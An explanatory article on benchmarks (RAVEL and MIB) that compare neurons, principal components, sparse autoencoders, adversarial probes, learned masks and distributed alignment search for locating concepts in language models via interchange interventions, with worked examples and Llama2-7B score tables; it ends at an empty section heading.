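# Benchmarks comparing neurons, principal components, sparse autoencoders and learned rotations for locating concepts in language models

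## What does it mean to locate a concept in a language model, and how is a claimed location tested?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Given "Paris is in the continent of", a capable model outputs "Europe", so the numbers it computes along the way must somehow encode the fact that Paris is in Europe. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study these internal numbers and try to find where in them a concept is encoded, such as the continent of a city, the gender of a noun, or the carried digit in a sum.

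Researchers have proposed that a concept might sit in single neurons, or in the directions along which the network's activity varies most, which principal component analysis (PCA) finds. It might also sit in entries of a large dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns without labels, or in directions that a supervised procedure finds by rotating the space of activity. New methods often came with their own ad hoc evaluations, which made the methods hard to compare. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared them on the attributes of entities such as cities, and *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared them on the intermediate steps of tasks such as addition. Both benchmarks copy the activity said to hold the concept from one run of the model into another and check whether the output changes as it should.

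### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers (its embedding). Most current models are transformers, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens next. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small network in its own right). Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's, while MLP layers work on each token's vector separately. Neither kind of layer overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it back in, so that after L layers the vector for a token is

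h = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer L.

This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last block, the model converts the stream at the final token into a score for every possible next token.

Researchers often look for concepts in the residual stream because layers pass information to later layers through it. Information that a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In Llama2-7B, the model that Huang and colleagues examined, it has 4,096 dimensions at each token and runs through 32 layers. They looked at the last token of the entity's name ("is" in "Paris"), since by that point the model has probably gathered its information about the entity.

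### Why one neuron takes part in several concepts

Mueller and colleagues use the word neuron for any single coordinate of such a vector, whether or not a non-linear function comes before it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) typically reserves the word for coordinates that the architecture makes special, for instance by applying a non-linear function to each of them separately, as in an MLP layer. "MLP neuron" is the safer name for the coordinates in an MLP layer that are treated this way.

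The simplest way to look for a concept is to check one neuron at a time. This often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model, only 5,203 (under 2 per cent) had a short explanation, written by the later model GPT-4, that captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activity. A neuron without a good explanation need not be polysemantic, since GPT-4 may have written a poor one, but the figure suggests that examining neurons one by one is unlikely to explain most of a model.

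Part of the reason is geometric. Networks seem to represent many concepts as directions in the space of activity, and a neuron is a direction that runs along one of the axes. Nothing in the design of the residual stream favours these axes. Rotating the whole stream, and every weight matrix that touches it to match, would produce a model with exactly the same outputs but quite different neurons. In practice, the axes of real residual streams do carry some special significance. The Anthropic study *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, the optimizer used in training, which normalises each dimension separately. But a weak preference for the axes does not mean that each concept has its own neuron.

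A network may also represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which is known as superposition. In one of the toy networks that Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained, five features had to fit into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was active only rarely, the network stored additional features in directions that were no longer at right angles, which caused some interference between them. These networks were tiny and trained on synthetic data, and the researchers say it is unclear how much carries over to real models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the broader idea to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986 on concepts spread over many units.

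### Swapping a feature between two prompts

If concepts do not line up with neurons, a method for locating them must be able to use other coordinates. A featurizer is a function F that maps a hidden vector h to new coordinates, together with an inverse that maps it back. A feature is the set of these coordinates that a method assigns to one concept. This definition is deliberately loose enough to cover very different methods. Features are sets of neurons if F leaves the vector unchanged, and sets of directions at right angles to one another if F is a rotation. A sparse autoencoder fits the definition only approximately, because its inverse recovers the vector with some error. The methods differ in how they arrive at F and how much supervision they get, but each produces a claim that particular coordinates, at a particular layer and token, hold the concept.

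Researchers test such a claim with an interchange intervention, which uses two prompts, a base and a source (Mueller and colleagues call the source the counterfactual input). They first run the model on the source and record the feature's value. Then they run the model on the base up to the chosen layer and token, map the vector there into the new coordinates, replace the feature's value with the recorded one, map the result back and let the run continue. The rest of the vector keeps its value from the base run.

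Huang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a candidate feature for "continent". The base is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is "Tokyo is a large city". If the feature encodes the continent, copying its value from the Tokyo run into the Paris run should change the output from "Europe" to "Asia". They then make the same swap on a new base, "People in Paris speak". The output should still be "French". If it becomes "Japanese", the feature also encodes the language, and perhaps everything else about the city.

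Copying a feature's value from a run on another prompt ensures that the feature takes that value on at least one real input. Setting the feature to zero or adding noise does not ensure this. Most values that one could write into a network never occur on any real input, and a change in output after writing such a value may reveal little about what the network does normally.

The same operation works when the concept is a step in a calculation. Mueller and colleagues hypothesise an algorithm for two-digit addition with a variable for the carry. This variable is 1 for the base "17+25=", because 7 and 5 make more than 9, and 0 for the source "30+47=". Setting the carry to 0 in the algorithm changes its answer to 17+25 from 42 to 32. If the experimenter swaps the matching feature inside the language model and the model also outputs 32, that is one piece of evidence that the feature acts as the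 carry. The feature's score is the share of such pairs on which the model and the algorithm agree.

### A worked example in two dimensions

A residual stream with two neurons is enough to show how the choice of coordinates decides the outcome. Suppose that the model stores two attributes, A and B, each of which is either +1 or −1. Attribute A lies along the direction u = (1, 1)/√2 and B along v = (1, −1)/√2, so the hidden vector is

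h = A·u + B·v.

Later layers recover A from the component of h along u, and B from the component along v. Suppose the base input has A = +1 and B = +1, so h = (1.41, 0), and the source input has A = −1 and B = −1, so h = (−1.41, 0). The goal is to flip A without changing B.

| Part swapped | Vector after the swap | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1.41, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| Neuron 1 | (−1.41, 0) | −1 | −1 |
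| Neuron 2 | (1.41, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| Component along u | (0, −1.41) | −1 | +1 |

Neuron 1 holds (A + B)/√2 and neuron 2 holds (A − B)/√2. Swapping neuron 1 therefore flips both attributes, and swapping neuron 2 flips neither, since it is zero on both inputs. No choice of neurons does the job. A featurizer that rotates h into its components along u and v turns the base into (1, 1) and the source into (−1, −1). Replacing the first number gives (−1, 1), and rotating back gives (0, −1.41), which is exactly the vector that the model would have produced for A = −1 and B = +1. In one line, the swap is

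h_new = h_base + u·(u · (h_source − h_base)).

Both neurons are polysemantic here even though the two-dimensional space contains only two concepts, at right angles to each other. Superposition makes the problem harder, but a mismatch between the neuron axes and the concept directions is enough on its own to cause polysemanticity.

The choice of source matters too. If the source had been A = −1 and B = +1, copying the entire vector would have flipped A and left B unchanged, so even this crude method would have passed. A pair of inputs can reveal a side effect on an attribute only if the inputs differ in that attribute. Tokyo is a useful source for Paris because the two cities differ in both continent and language. Madrid is on the same continent as Paris, so using it as the source would not test whether a feature carries the continent.

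*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that should output "true" only when both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when the neurons add up to more than 1.8. The output is correct for all four possible inputs. If neuron 1 stored the first input, then replacing its value on the base (0, 1) with its value on the source (1, 1) should produce "true". But neuron 1 takes the value 0.60 from the source and neuron 2 keeps 0.94 from the base, so the total is only 1.54 and the output is "false". Undoing the rotation before the swap and restoring it afterwards gives neuron values of 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, so the output is "true". A researcher who tested only individual neurons would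 wrongly conclude that the network does not store its inputs separately. A failed swap is therefore evidence against the set of coordinates tested, but the concept may still be present in another set.

### Reading a concept and causing a behaviour

An older method that takes less compute is to train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept from the model's hidden vectors. If the probe predicts well, the vectors contain information about the concept, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) attributes this limitation to training the probe separately, after the model is finished, so that the probe's accuracy doesn't depend on what the model outputs.

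A probe can find a concept in a direction that the model does not use. Suppose the two-neuron model had a third neuron that held a copy of A, with every later weight on it set to zero. A probe on that neuron would predict A perfectly, but swapping the neuron's value would not change the output. Probe results are also misleading when attributes are correlated. For the base and source in the table, the sign of neuron 1 predicts both A and B without error.

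This happens outside toy examples. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), who built training data in which some linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the resulting models. Other studies he reviews trained probes on networks with random weights and could still decode a good deal of information. A flexible probe may also simply memorise its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this by giving probes randomised labels, which only memorisation can get right, and found that non-linear probes tended to do almost as well on these as on the real ones. Simpler probes partly remedy memorisation, but they don't show whether the model uses the information they find. Even the simplest linear probe would give a misleading result for the third neuron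 above.

An interchange intervention closes much of that gap, because its result is a change in what the model outputs. But the intervention can change too much. Copying the whole residual stream from "Tokyo" into "Paris" may well change the continent, along with the language, the country and the time zone. That would show that the vector matters, but it wouldn't show which part of the vector encodes the continent. Preserving the other attributes isn't enough either, since changing a feature that has no effect preserves all of them. Benchmarks therefore test whether changing the feature at a claimed location both changes the intended behaviour and leaves the rest alone.

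## How does each method find its features, and how much help does it get?

To locate a concept in a hidden vector, a researcher needs a set of coordinates for the vector and a way to choose the ones that carry the concept. Labels can help with either. PCA, for example, builds its coordinates without labels, but choosing the principal components that carry a city's continent requires knowing the continents. When a results table lists a method as unsupervised, that may mean only that its coordinates were built without labels.

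In the formulas below, h is the hidden vector on the base input, h′ is the matching vector on the source input, and n is the number of neurons in each (4,096 in Llama2-7B).

### Swapping the whole vector

The method that gets the least help replaces the whole vector h with h′. Its featurizer leaves the vector unchanged, and its feature consists of all n coordinates. It needs no training and does not separate one attribute from another. Huang and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues both include it as a baseline.

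This baseline can do poorly even when the vector contains the concept. On multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues found that swapping the whole vector often failed to transfer the answer letter, because the vector also carried information about the order of the options. DAS could transfer the letter at almost every layer.

### Principal components

PCA finds the direction along which a collection of hidden vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on until it has n directions. These directions form the columns of a matrix P. The featurizer is F(h) = Pᵀh, and multiplying by P undoes it. Huang and colleagues computed P from training prompts about one type of entity, such as cities. They first standardized each neuron to mean zero and variance one, and they reversed this step after each swap.

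The two-neuron model from the previous section shows when variance is a poor guide. If attributes A and B vary independently and A varies more, PCA returns the right directions, u and v. If A and B instead vary equally but have a positive correlation ρ, as the continent and language of a city do, the principal directions are the original neurons, with variance 1 + ρ along neuron 1 and 1 − ρ along neuron 2. PCA then returns two directions that each mix both attributes.

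PCA doesn't indicate which components encode an attribute, so Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the components. An L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the classifier's weights to its loss, pushed most of the weights to zero. The components whose weights stayed above a small threshold became the feature. Whatever the strength of the penalty, the selected components overlapped heavily with those of greatest variance, and for most attributes the feature with the most components scored best.

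### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the n neurons with a much longer list of coordinates, most of which are zero on any one input. An encoder computes this list, f, and a decoder turns it back into an approximation ĥ of the original vector:

f = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_d is a direction in the original space, and the decoder adds these directions together in proportion to the entries of f. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, give the standard training loss, which researchers average over a large number of vectors:

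loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The squared distance keeps the reconstruction close to the original, while the sum of the entries of f, weighted by λ, keeps most of them at zero. Top-k SAEs enforce sparsity directly by keeping only the largest few entries. Researchers hope the active entries will correspond to concepts people recognise, but the loss does not refer to any concept.

The two benchmarks tested different SAEs. Huang and colleagues trained their own, with 16,384 features, on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each entity type. Every sentence mentioned an entity from the training set. They chose features for an attribute with the same kind of L1 classifier they used for PCA. Mueller and colleagues used SAEs from two public collections, GemmaScope and LlamaScope.

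### What a rotation keeps and an SAE loses

PCA's coordinates lose nothing. The columns of P are unit vectors at right angles to one another, so PPᵀ is the identity matrix, and PPᵀh equals h up to rounding in the computer's arithmetic. The same holds for any other rotation. An SAE offers no such guarantee. The part of the vector that the decoder fails to rebuild is the reconstruction error,

e = h − ĥ.

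If an experimenter encodes the base vector and decodes it without swapping any features, the model continues from h − e instead of h. Its answers may change even though no concept has changed.

Chaudhary and Geiger measured this damage in GPT-2 small, using 40 cities whose country and continent the model could name correctly. They replaced the vector at the city's name with its SAE reconstruction and made no swap. At layer 1, the model still gave 95 per cent of the correct answers with a top-k SAE from OpenAI, but almost none with one of the two "Apollo" SAEs they tested. The size of the error is only a rough guide to the damage. At layer 5, an Apollo SAE of the same design had more than three times the squared error of OpenAI's, yet the model still gave 84 per cent of the correct answers on one set of prompts and 76 per cent on the other, against 88 and 90 per cent with OpenAI's. That Apollo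 SAE had been trained partly with losses on the model's later activations and outputs, which may be why its large error did comparatively little harm.

Mueller and colleagues repair the damage by adding the base input's error back after decoding. If f* is the list f with the selected entries taken from the source, the new vector is

h_new = W_d f* + b_d + e = h + W_d(f* − f).

When f* equals f, this gives back exactly h. Otherwise, the result differs from h only along the decoder directions of the swapped entries. But the correction cannot recover a concept that the dictionary missed. Any information about the continent that lies in e keeps its value for Paris, whichever entries the experimenter swaps.

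Huang and colleagues define the inverse as the decoder alone, and they warn that a larger reconstruction error makes the method less faithful to the model. Some of an SAE's shortfall on RAVEL could therefore come from inaccurate reconstruction, even if its features were good.

### An adversarial probe

The relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP) uses attribute labels to build the coordinates themselves. It comes from research on erasing information, such as gender, from vectors that represent words. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, train a linear classifier θ against a set of k orthogonal unit vectors, which form the rows of a matrix W. The product WᵀWh is the part of h that lies along these k directions, and (I − WᵀW)h is what remains without them. Training adjusts θ to predict the attribute a from the remainder, and adjusts W to make that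 prediction fail:

min over θ, max over W: Σ CE(θᵀ(I − WᵀW)h, a)

CE is cross-entropy, a loss that is low when the correct answer gets a high probability. The feature is the set of directions that W has to remove to make the classifier fail.

Optimising over exact projections is awkward because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore let W's projection partially remove a direction during training, which is why the method is called "relaxed". They alternate between improving the classifier and changing the projection to raise the classifier's loss, then bring the projection back into the permitted range. Huang and colleagues ran 100 iterations and took the k directions from the final projection.

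Removing the direction of one ordinary probe would often not be enough, since a classifier may still be able to read the concept from other directions. An earlier method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a probe, removes its direction and repeats. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, for linear regression, this procedure does not generally find the smallest set of directions to remove. Their own method also uses orthogonal projections. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) shows that these generally change the vector more than erasing the concept requires.

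RLAP doesn't run the language model on a swapped vector, so like any probe it can pick up directions that the model does not use. Correlated attributes are a more practical concern. Knowing a city's language helps to predict its continent, so W may also have to remove directions that encode the city's language to prevent any linear prediction of the continent.

Classifiers also have trouble with attributes that take a different value for almost every entity. Each verb has its own past tense, so training a classifier on half of the verbs doesn't expose it to the correct labels for the others. At layer 7, Huang and colleagues' linear probes reached an accuracy of 0.96 on the continents of unseen cities and 0.00 on the past tenses of unseen verbs. Training on swaps doesn't require a fixed list of classes, because the answer comes from the language model's vocabulary.

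### A learned mask over neurons

A learned mask keeps the neurons as coordinates and trains only the choice among them. RAVEL calls the method Differential Binary Masking and MIB calls it Desiderata-Based Masking, so both abbreviate it as DBM. Each neuron i has a trainable number mᵢ. A sigmoid function σ turns this into a value between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the neuron's activity comes from the source:

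h_new = (1 − σ(m/T)) ∘ h + σ(m/T) ∘ h′

Here ∘ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The language model continues from the mixed vector, and training lowers

loss = CE(output after the swap, expected output) + λ‖m‖₁.

For the Paris and Tokyo prompts, the expected output is "Asia". The language model's own weights stay fixed, and only m changes.

The finished mask should either swap a neuron or leave it alone, but gradient descent can't train a hard switch directly. Training therefore starts with a soft mask and sharpens it by lowering the temperature T. Mueller and colleagues lowered T from 1 to 0.01. A neuron with m = 0.05 would take 51 per cent of its value from the source at the start and 99 per cent at the end. With m = −0.05, the share would fall from 49 to 1 per cent.

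The L1 penalty λ‖m‖₁ keeps the feature small by pulling entries of m towards zero. An entry of zero gives a mask value of one half, which is too low for the neuron to be included in the feature. Huang and colleagues got their best results with λ around 0.001, whereas Mueller and colleagues used no penalty.

This kind of mask cannot rotate anything, so training it on swaps would not help it separate A from B in the two-neuron model.

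### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions from the same kind of swap. It trains k orthogonal unit vectors, again the rows of a matrix W, and intervenes with

h_new = (I − WᵀW)h + WᵀWh′.

The new vector matches the source along the k learned directions and the base everywhere else. With k = 1 and W set to the direction u, this is the swap that flipped A and left B unchanged in the two-neuron model. Researchers can test RLAP's directions with the same formula, since RLAP and DAS differ only in how they find W.

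DAS starts from random directions. For each pair of inputs, the loss is the cross-entropy between the output after the swap and the one that the hypothesis predicts:

loss = CE(output after the swap, expected output)

Gradient descent then rotates the directions slightly to lower this loss, keeping them at right angles to one another. Geiger and colleagues, who introduced DAS, hold the neural network and the hypothesised algorithm fixed, so training changes only the alignment between them.

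Before DAS, researchers searched for such alignments by trying groups of neurons one after another. Geiger and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. They hypothesised that the network first computes whether the objects in each pair are equal. In the first layer, the best group of neurons from their search gave an interchange intervention accuracy of 60 per cent, compared with about 50 for guessing. Restricting the rotation that DAS had learned to the nearest neuron axes gave 73 per cent. The rotation itself reached 100 per cent in the best setting. These accuracies are on the training data, in a network with only 16 neurons per layer, but they show how much a search confined to neurons can miss.

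The original method learned a full n × n rotation and used its first k coordinates as the feature. The intervention formula doesn't use the other coordinates, so both benchmarks learn only the k directions. For 128 directions in Llama2-7B, they learn about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

In both benchmarks, the researcher sets k, the number of directions to swap. Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048, and one of the larger sizes worked best for most attributes. Mueller and colleagues fixed k at 16 for the carry in addition and at half the width of the residual stream for the answer letter in multiple-choice questions. Chaudhary and Geiger instead trained a rotation and a mask together, so that training determines k.

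The choice of k matters because the loss measures only the target attribute. If k equals n, then WᵀW is the identity matrix and DAS swaps the whole vector. A large feature can therefore change the continent reliably but also change the language, without raising the loss. The multi-task versions of DAS and the learned mask add a loss term that penalizes these unwanted changes.

### Choosing coordinates by prediction or by intervention

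Huang and colleagues chose principal components and SAE features by how well these predicted the attribute, while Mueller and colleagues used the learned mask to choose them by the effect of swapping them. The mask works with any coordinates. It mixes F(h) with F(h′) instead of h with h′, and the inverse of F maps the result back. Chaudhary and Geiger had earlier used the mask this way to select SAE features in GPT-2 small.

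The classifier and the mask can select different features from the same dictionary. A classifier may select a coordinate that the model does not use, whereas swapping such a coordinate does not improve a mask's result. The classifier may also select too few coordinates. Suppose 20 SAE features each carry some information about the continent. Three of them might be enough to predict it, and the L1 penalty favours dropping the other 17. If the experimenter swaps only those three, the other 17 still indicate Europe, and the model may well keep answering "Europe".

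If an SAE scores below DAS on RAVEL, its dictionary may lack good features, or the classifier may have failed to select them. On MIB, neurons, principal components and SAE features all go through a learned mask, so differences between their scores are better evidence about the coordinates. The comparison is still imperfect, because the mask has more to learn from the same data when there are more coordinates. Even so, a low score for SAE features on MIB is stronger evidence against the features than a low score on RAVEL. Comparing masked neurons with DAS on MIB also comes close to measuring what a rotation adds.

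The labels in the results tables can hide this difference. Huang and colleagues list PCA and the SAE as unsupervised, although a classifier trained on attribute labels selected the features for both. Mueller and colleagues also describe PCA and SAEs as unsupervised, but they used the hypothesised algorithm to supervise feature selection for both, just as they used it to supervise DAS.

### Labels, interventions and cost

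The table gives the training times that Huang and colleagues measured for most of these methods on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card. The counts of learned numbers assume 4,096 neurons and leave out the classifiers that choose features for PCA and the SAE and those that train against RLAP.

| Method | Labels used | Does training include interventions? | Numbers learned | Reported training time |
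|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | None | No training | None | None |
| PCA | None to build; attribute values (RAVEL) or expected outputs (MIB) to choose | Only when choosing, and only on MIB | 16.8 million, computed directly | Not reported |
| SAE with 16,384 features | Same as PCA | Same as PCA | About 134 million | About 100 seconds per pass over 100,000 examples |
| RLAP | Attribute values | No | About 524,000 for 128 directions | 1 hour per 100 iterations for 128 directions |
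| Learned mask over neurons | Expected outputs after swaps | Yes | 4,096 | About 35 seconds per 1,000 examples |
| DAS | Expected outputs after swaps | Yes | About 524,000 for 128 directions | About 50 seconds per 1,000 examples |

The SAE has by far the most parameters to learn, but it trains fastest per example because its training doesn't run the language model. The 100 seconds don't include collecting the activations beforehand. DAS and the mask have to run the language model on every example and pass gradients back through its later layers.

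Mueller and colleagues trained on about 30,000 examples for the attributes of cities. At Huang and colleagues' speed, DAS would need about 25 minutes for that many examples and the mask about 18, though the two groups used different models. A researcher has to repeat this training for each attribute and each layer, while one SAE provides candidate features for every concept at its layer.

RLAP and DAS require someone to know much the same facts, such as that Tokyo is in Asia. DAS also uses the language model's response to each swap, so it can discard directions that predict the continent without affecting the answer.

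### Training on the score

DAS and the learned mask are trained on nearly the same quantity that the benchmarks score. Their loss measures how much probability the model gives to the expected answer after a swap, and the score counts how often the model gives that answer. On RAVEL this applies to the Cause score, which is half of the total. The single-task versions are not trained on the other half, the Iso score. On MIB, Mueller and colleagues say they train both the masks and the DAS features to maximise the faithfulness metric on the training data.

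The tests use new examples. RAVEL has one setting with unseen entities and another with unseen prompt templates, and in each it reserves half of the material for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for testing. A method that only memorised its training cities would do badly on the unseen ones. But DAS is trained on the exact operation that the test performs, while PCA and the SAE are fitted to other objectives. All the trained methods benefit somewhat from the scoring rule, because Huang and colleagues tuned the settings of each one, such as the number of RLAP directions, on the tuning data.

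Mueller and colleagues therefore find it unsurprising that DAS does best, and they treat its score as a "skyline", a high mark for judging unsupervised methods. A high DAS score on new examples shows that some set of directions at that location can change the output as the hypothesis predicts, but the model itself may not use those directions. Chaudhary and Geiger point out that an SAE whose features spanned the same directions could match DAS, so when an SAE scores lower, either the SAE or the procedure for choosing among its features has missed something that a linear method can find.

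## How well do the methods separate the attributes of an entity on RAVEL?

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) contains facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, and prompts for eliciting them from a language model. Huang and colleagues built it to test whether a method can change one fact about an entity inside the model without changing the others. In their tests on Llama2-7B, DAS had the highest average score among the methods trained on one attribute at a time. The scores are easy to misread because an intervention that changes nothing would get almost 50 out of 100.

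### Entities, attributes and prompts

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Prompt templates | Kept for Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Country, language, latitude, longitude, timezone, continent | 3,552 | 150 | 800 entities, 90 templates |
| Nobel laureate | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 928 | 100 | 600 entities, 60 templates |
| Verb | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular | 986 | 60 | 600 entities, 40 templates |
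| Physical object | Biological category, colour, size, texture | 563 | 60 | 400 entities, 40 templates |
| Occupation | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 50 | 400 entities, 30 templates |

Every entity has a value for each attribute of its type. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for RAVEL*, for example, lists Seattle's values as North America, United States, English, latitude 48, longitude −122 and timezone America/Los_Angeles.

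Huang and colleagues chose attributes that are related in different ways. A city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. Its timezone is a good clue to its country but doesn't determine it. Latitude and longitude are less correlated than either pair, but both are numbers, so a method can't tell them apart by the kind of answer. The number of possible values also varies a lot. Texture is either hard or soft, while each of the 986 verbs has its own past tense.

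The benchmark has two kinds of prompt. Attribute prompts, such as "Paris is in the continent of", are completed with the value of an attribute. Some include solved examples, and some imitate a JSON file, since a model's training data may contain many facts in that form. Entity prompts are Wikipedia excerpts that mention the entity but don't call for any of its attributes. The base input is always an attribute prompt, so that there is an answer to check. The source input can be either kind. If it is an entity prompt that mentions Tokyo, the feature has to encode Tokyo's continent even though nothing in the text calls for it.

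Huang and colleagues kept the entities and templates on which Llama2-7B was most accurate, because a swap cannot show where a model stores a fact that it can't produce. On the prompts they kept, its accuracy ranged from 94.3 per cent for Nobel laureates and physical objects to 97.1 per cent for cities. For latitude and longitude, they accepted answers within 2 degrees of the true value. The results therefore describe entities about which the model is usually right, and may not apply to obscure ones.

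In the Entity setting, the test uses new entities with familiar templates, and in the Context setting it uses new templates with familiar entities. Methods that learn from labels can do much worse on new entities. Huang and colleagues' linear probes reached at least 0.99 accuracy on every attribute of familiar entities, but on unseen cities their accuracy was 0.78 for country, 0.60 for language and 0.13 for longitude.

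### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

The score for an attribute A combines the rate of intended changes with the rate at which other attributes survive:

Cause(A) = share of swaps after which the model gives the source entity's value of A, when the base prompt asks for A

Iso(A) = share of swaps after which the model gives the base entity's value of another attribute, when the base prompt asks for that attribute, averaged over all the other attributes

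Disentangle(A) = ½ · (Cause(A) + Iso(A))

One example in the code that Huang and colleagues published with the benchmark uses the base prompt "city to country: Rome is in Italy. Tokyo is in" and the source fragment "in what is now southern Vancouver". If the feature under test is meant to encode the country, the model should output "Canada" after the swap, and the result counts towards the Cause score. If the feature is meant to encode another attribute, such as language, the model should still output "Japan", and the result counts towards the Iso score.

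The scores of single-task DAS on cities in the Entity setting show how the averages are calculated. All scores are percentages, and the last column is the mean of the previous two.

| Attribute changed | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 57.0 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 55.2 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 58.0 |
| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 53.5 |
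| Timezone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 72.5 |

For the continent, the Disentangle score is (86.4 + 67.3)/2 = 76.9. DAS's score for cities is 62.1, the average of the six Disentangle scores. It scores 55.5 for Nobel laureates, 51.8 for verbs, 61.1 for physical objects and 51.8 for occupations, and the mean of all five types is 56.5. This mean weights each type equally, although the Entity test has about 15,000 pairs of inputs for cities and 4,000 for physical objects.

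### What an intervention that does nothing would score

If an intervention leaves the hidden vector unchanged, the model answers every base prompt as it normally would. It almost never gives the source entity's value, so the Cause score is about 0. The Iso score is the model's ordinary accuracy, because the benchmark compares the output with the correct answer. Llama2-7B's accuracy averages 95.4 per cent over the five entity types, so the average of Cause and Iso would be about 47.7. Huang and colleagues don't report this baseline, but it can be calculated from the accuracies they give.

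The calculation assumes that the two entities in a pair differ in the target attribute. When they share a value, an unchanged answer counts as a success, so many such pairs would raise the baseline. One result suggests that they were rare. For the size of physical objects, which has only four values, the learned mask over neurons had an Iso score of 98.0 and a Cause score of 2.0. At least a quarter of random pairs would have shared a size, and such a mild intervention should then have had a much higher Cause score.

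The two-neuron model, where the goal was to flip A without changing B, shows why many different failures score near 50. Swapping nothing, or only neuron 2, changes neither attribute, so the Cause score is 0 and the Iso score is 100. Swapping neuron 1, or both neurons, changes both attributes, so the Cause score is 100 and the Iso score is 0. All four choices have a Disentangle score of 50, and only the rotated direction u scores 100.

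### The scores on Llama2-7B

Huang and colleagues tested each method at every layer, on the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name, and reported the best score. MDBM and MDAS are the multi-task versions of the mask and DAS. MDAS has the highest scores. The last two columns show each score minus 47.7, the estimated score for doing nothing.

| Method | Entity | Context | Entity minus 47.7 | Context minus 47.7 |
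|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 | −7.2 | −8.2 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 | −8.2 | −8.6 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| RLAP | 48.8 | 50.9 | +1.1 | +3.2 |
| DBM (masked neurons) | 52.2 | 49.8 | +4.5 | +2.1 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | +8.8 | +9.6 |
| MDBM | 53.7 | 53.9 | +6.0 | +6.2 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | +12.4 | +17.9 |

DAS's Entity score is only 8 per cent higher than that of masked neurons, but its gain over the do-nothing baseline is about twice as large as theirs. Both methods train on the same kind of swaps, so this gap is fair evidence that rotating the coordinates helps on these tasks. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because a penalty determines the size of the mask while the researcher chooses the number of directions in DAS.

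Swapping the whole vector scores lower than doing nothing. Its Cause and Iso scores in the Entity setting must add up to 81.0, so its average Cause score can't exceed that, and at least 19 per cent of complete swaps at this token failed to produce the source entity's value. The model may read part of the entity's name from earlier tokens. Later tokens may also have picked up information about the base entity in the layers before the swap. In either case, some of the fact would lie outside the vector that all of these methods work on.

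PCA scores about the same as the whole vector, as one would expect, since its largest features usually did best. On verbs in the Entity setting, for example, it had an average Cause score of 78.6 and an Iso score of 4.0. Dropping all of the selected components would have raised its overall score from 39.5 to about 47.7.

The SAE's average score is no better than doing nothing would achieve, and many of its features barely affected the target attribute. In the Entity setting, its feature for a city's language had an Iso score of 91.8 and a Cause score of 5.0, for a Disentangle score of 48.4. On the same attribute, DAS had an Iso score of 36.3 and a Cause score of 74.0, for a Disentangle score of 55.2. These simple averages are fairly close, even though the SAE feature almost never changed the language and the DAS feature usually did. A harmonic mean, which is low whenever either part is low,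 would be 9 for the SAE and 49 for DAS.

Some SAE features did have large effects. The one for a city's country had a Cause score of 70.0 and an Iso score of 40.4, and the one for a laureate's gender had 63.7 and 71.3, which is well above the result of doing nothing. Others did worse than doing nothing. Swapping the feature for an occupation's duty made the model give the source's duty in only 4.0 per cent of cases and lowered the Iso score to 68.9. The SAE's uncorrected reconstruction error could produce this pattern, but so could swapping the wrong features, and the scores alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

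### Where single-task DAS loses

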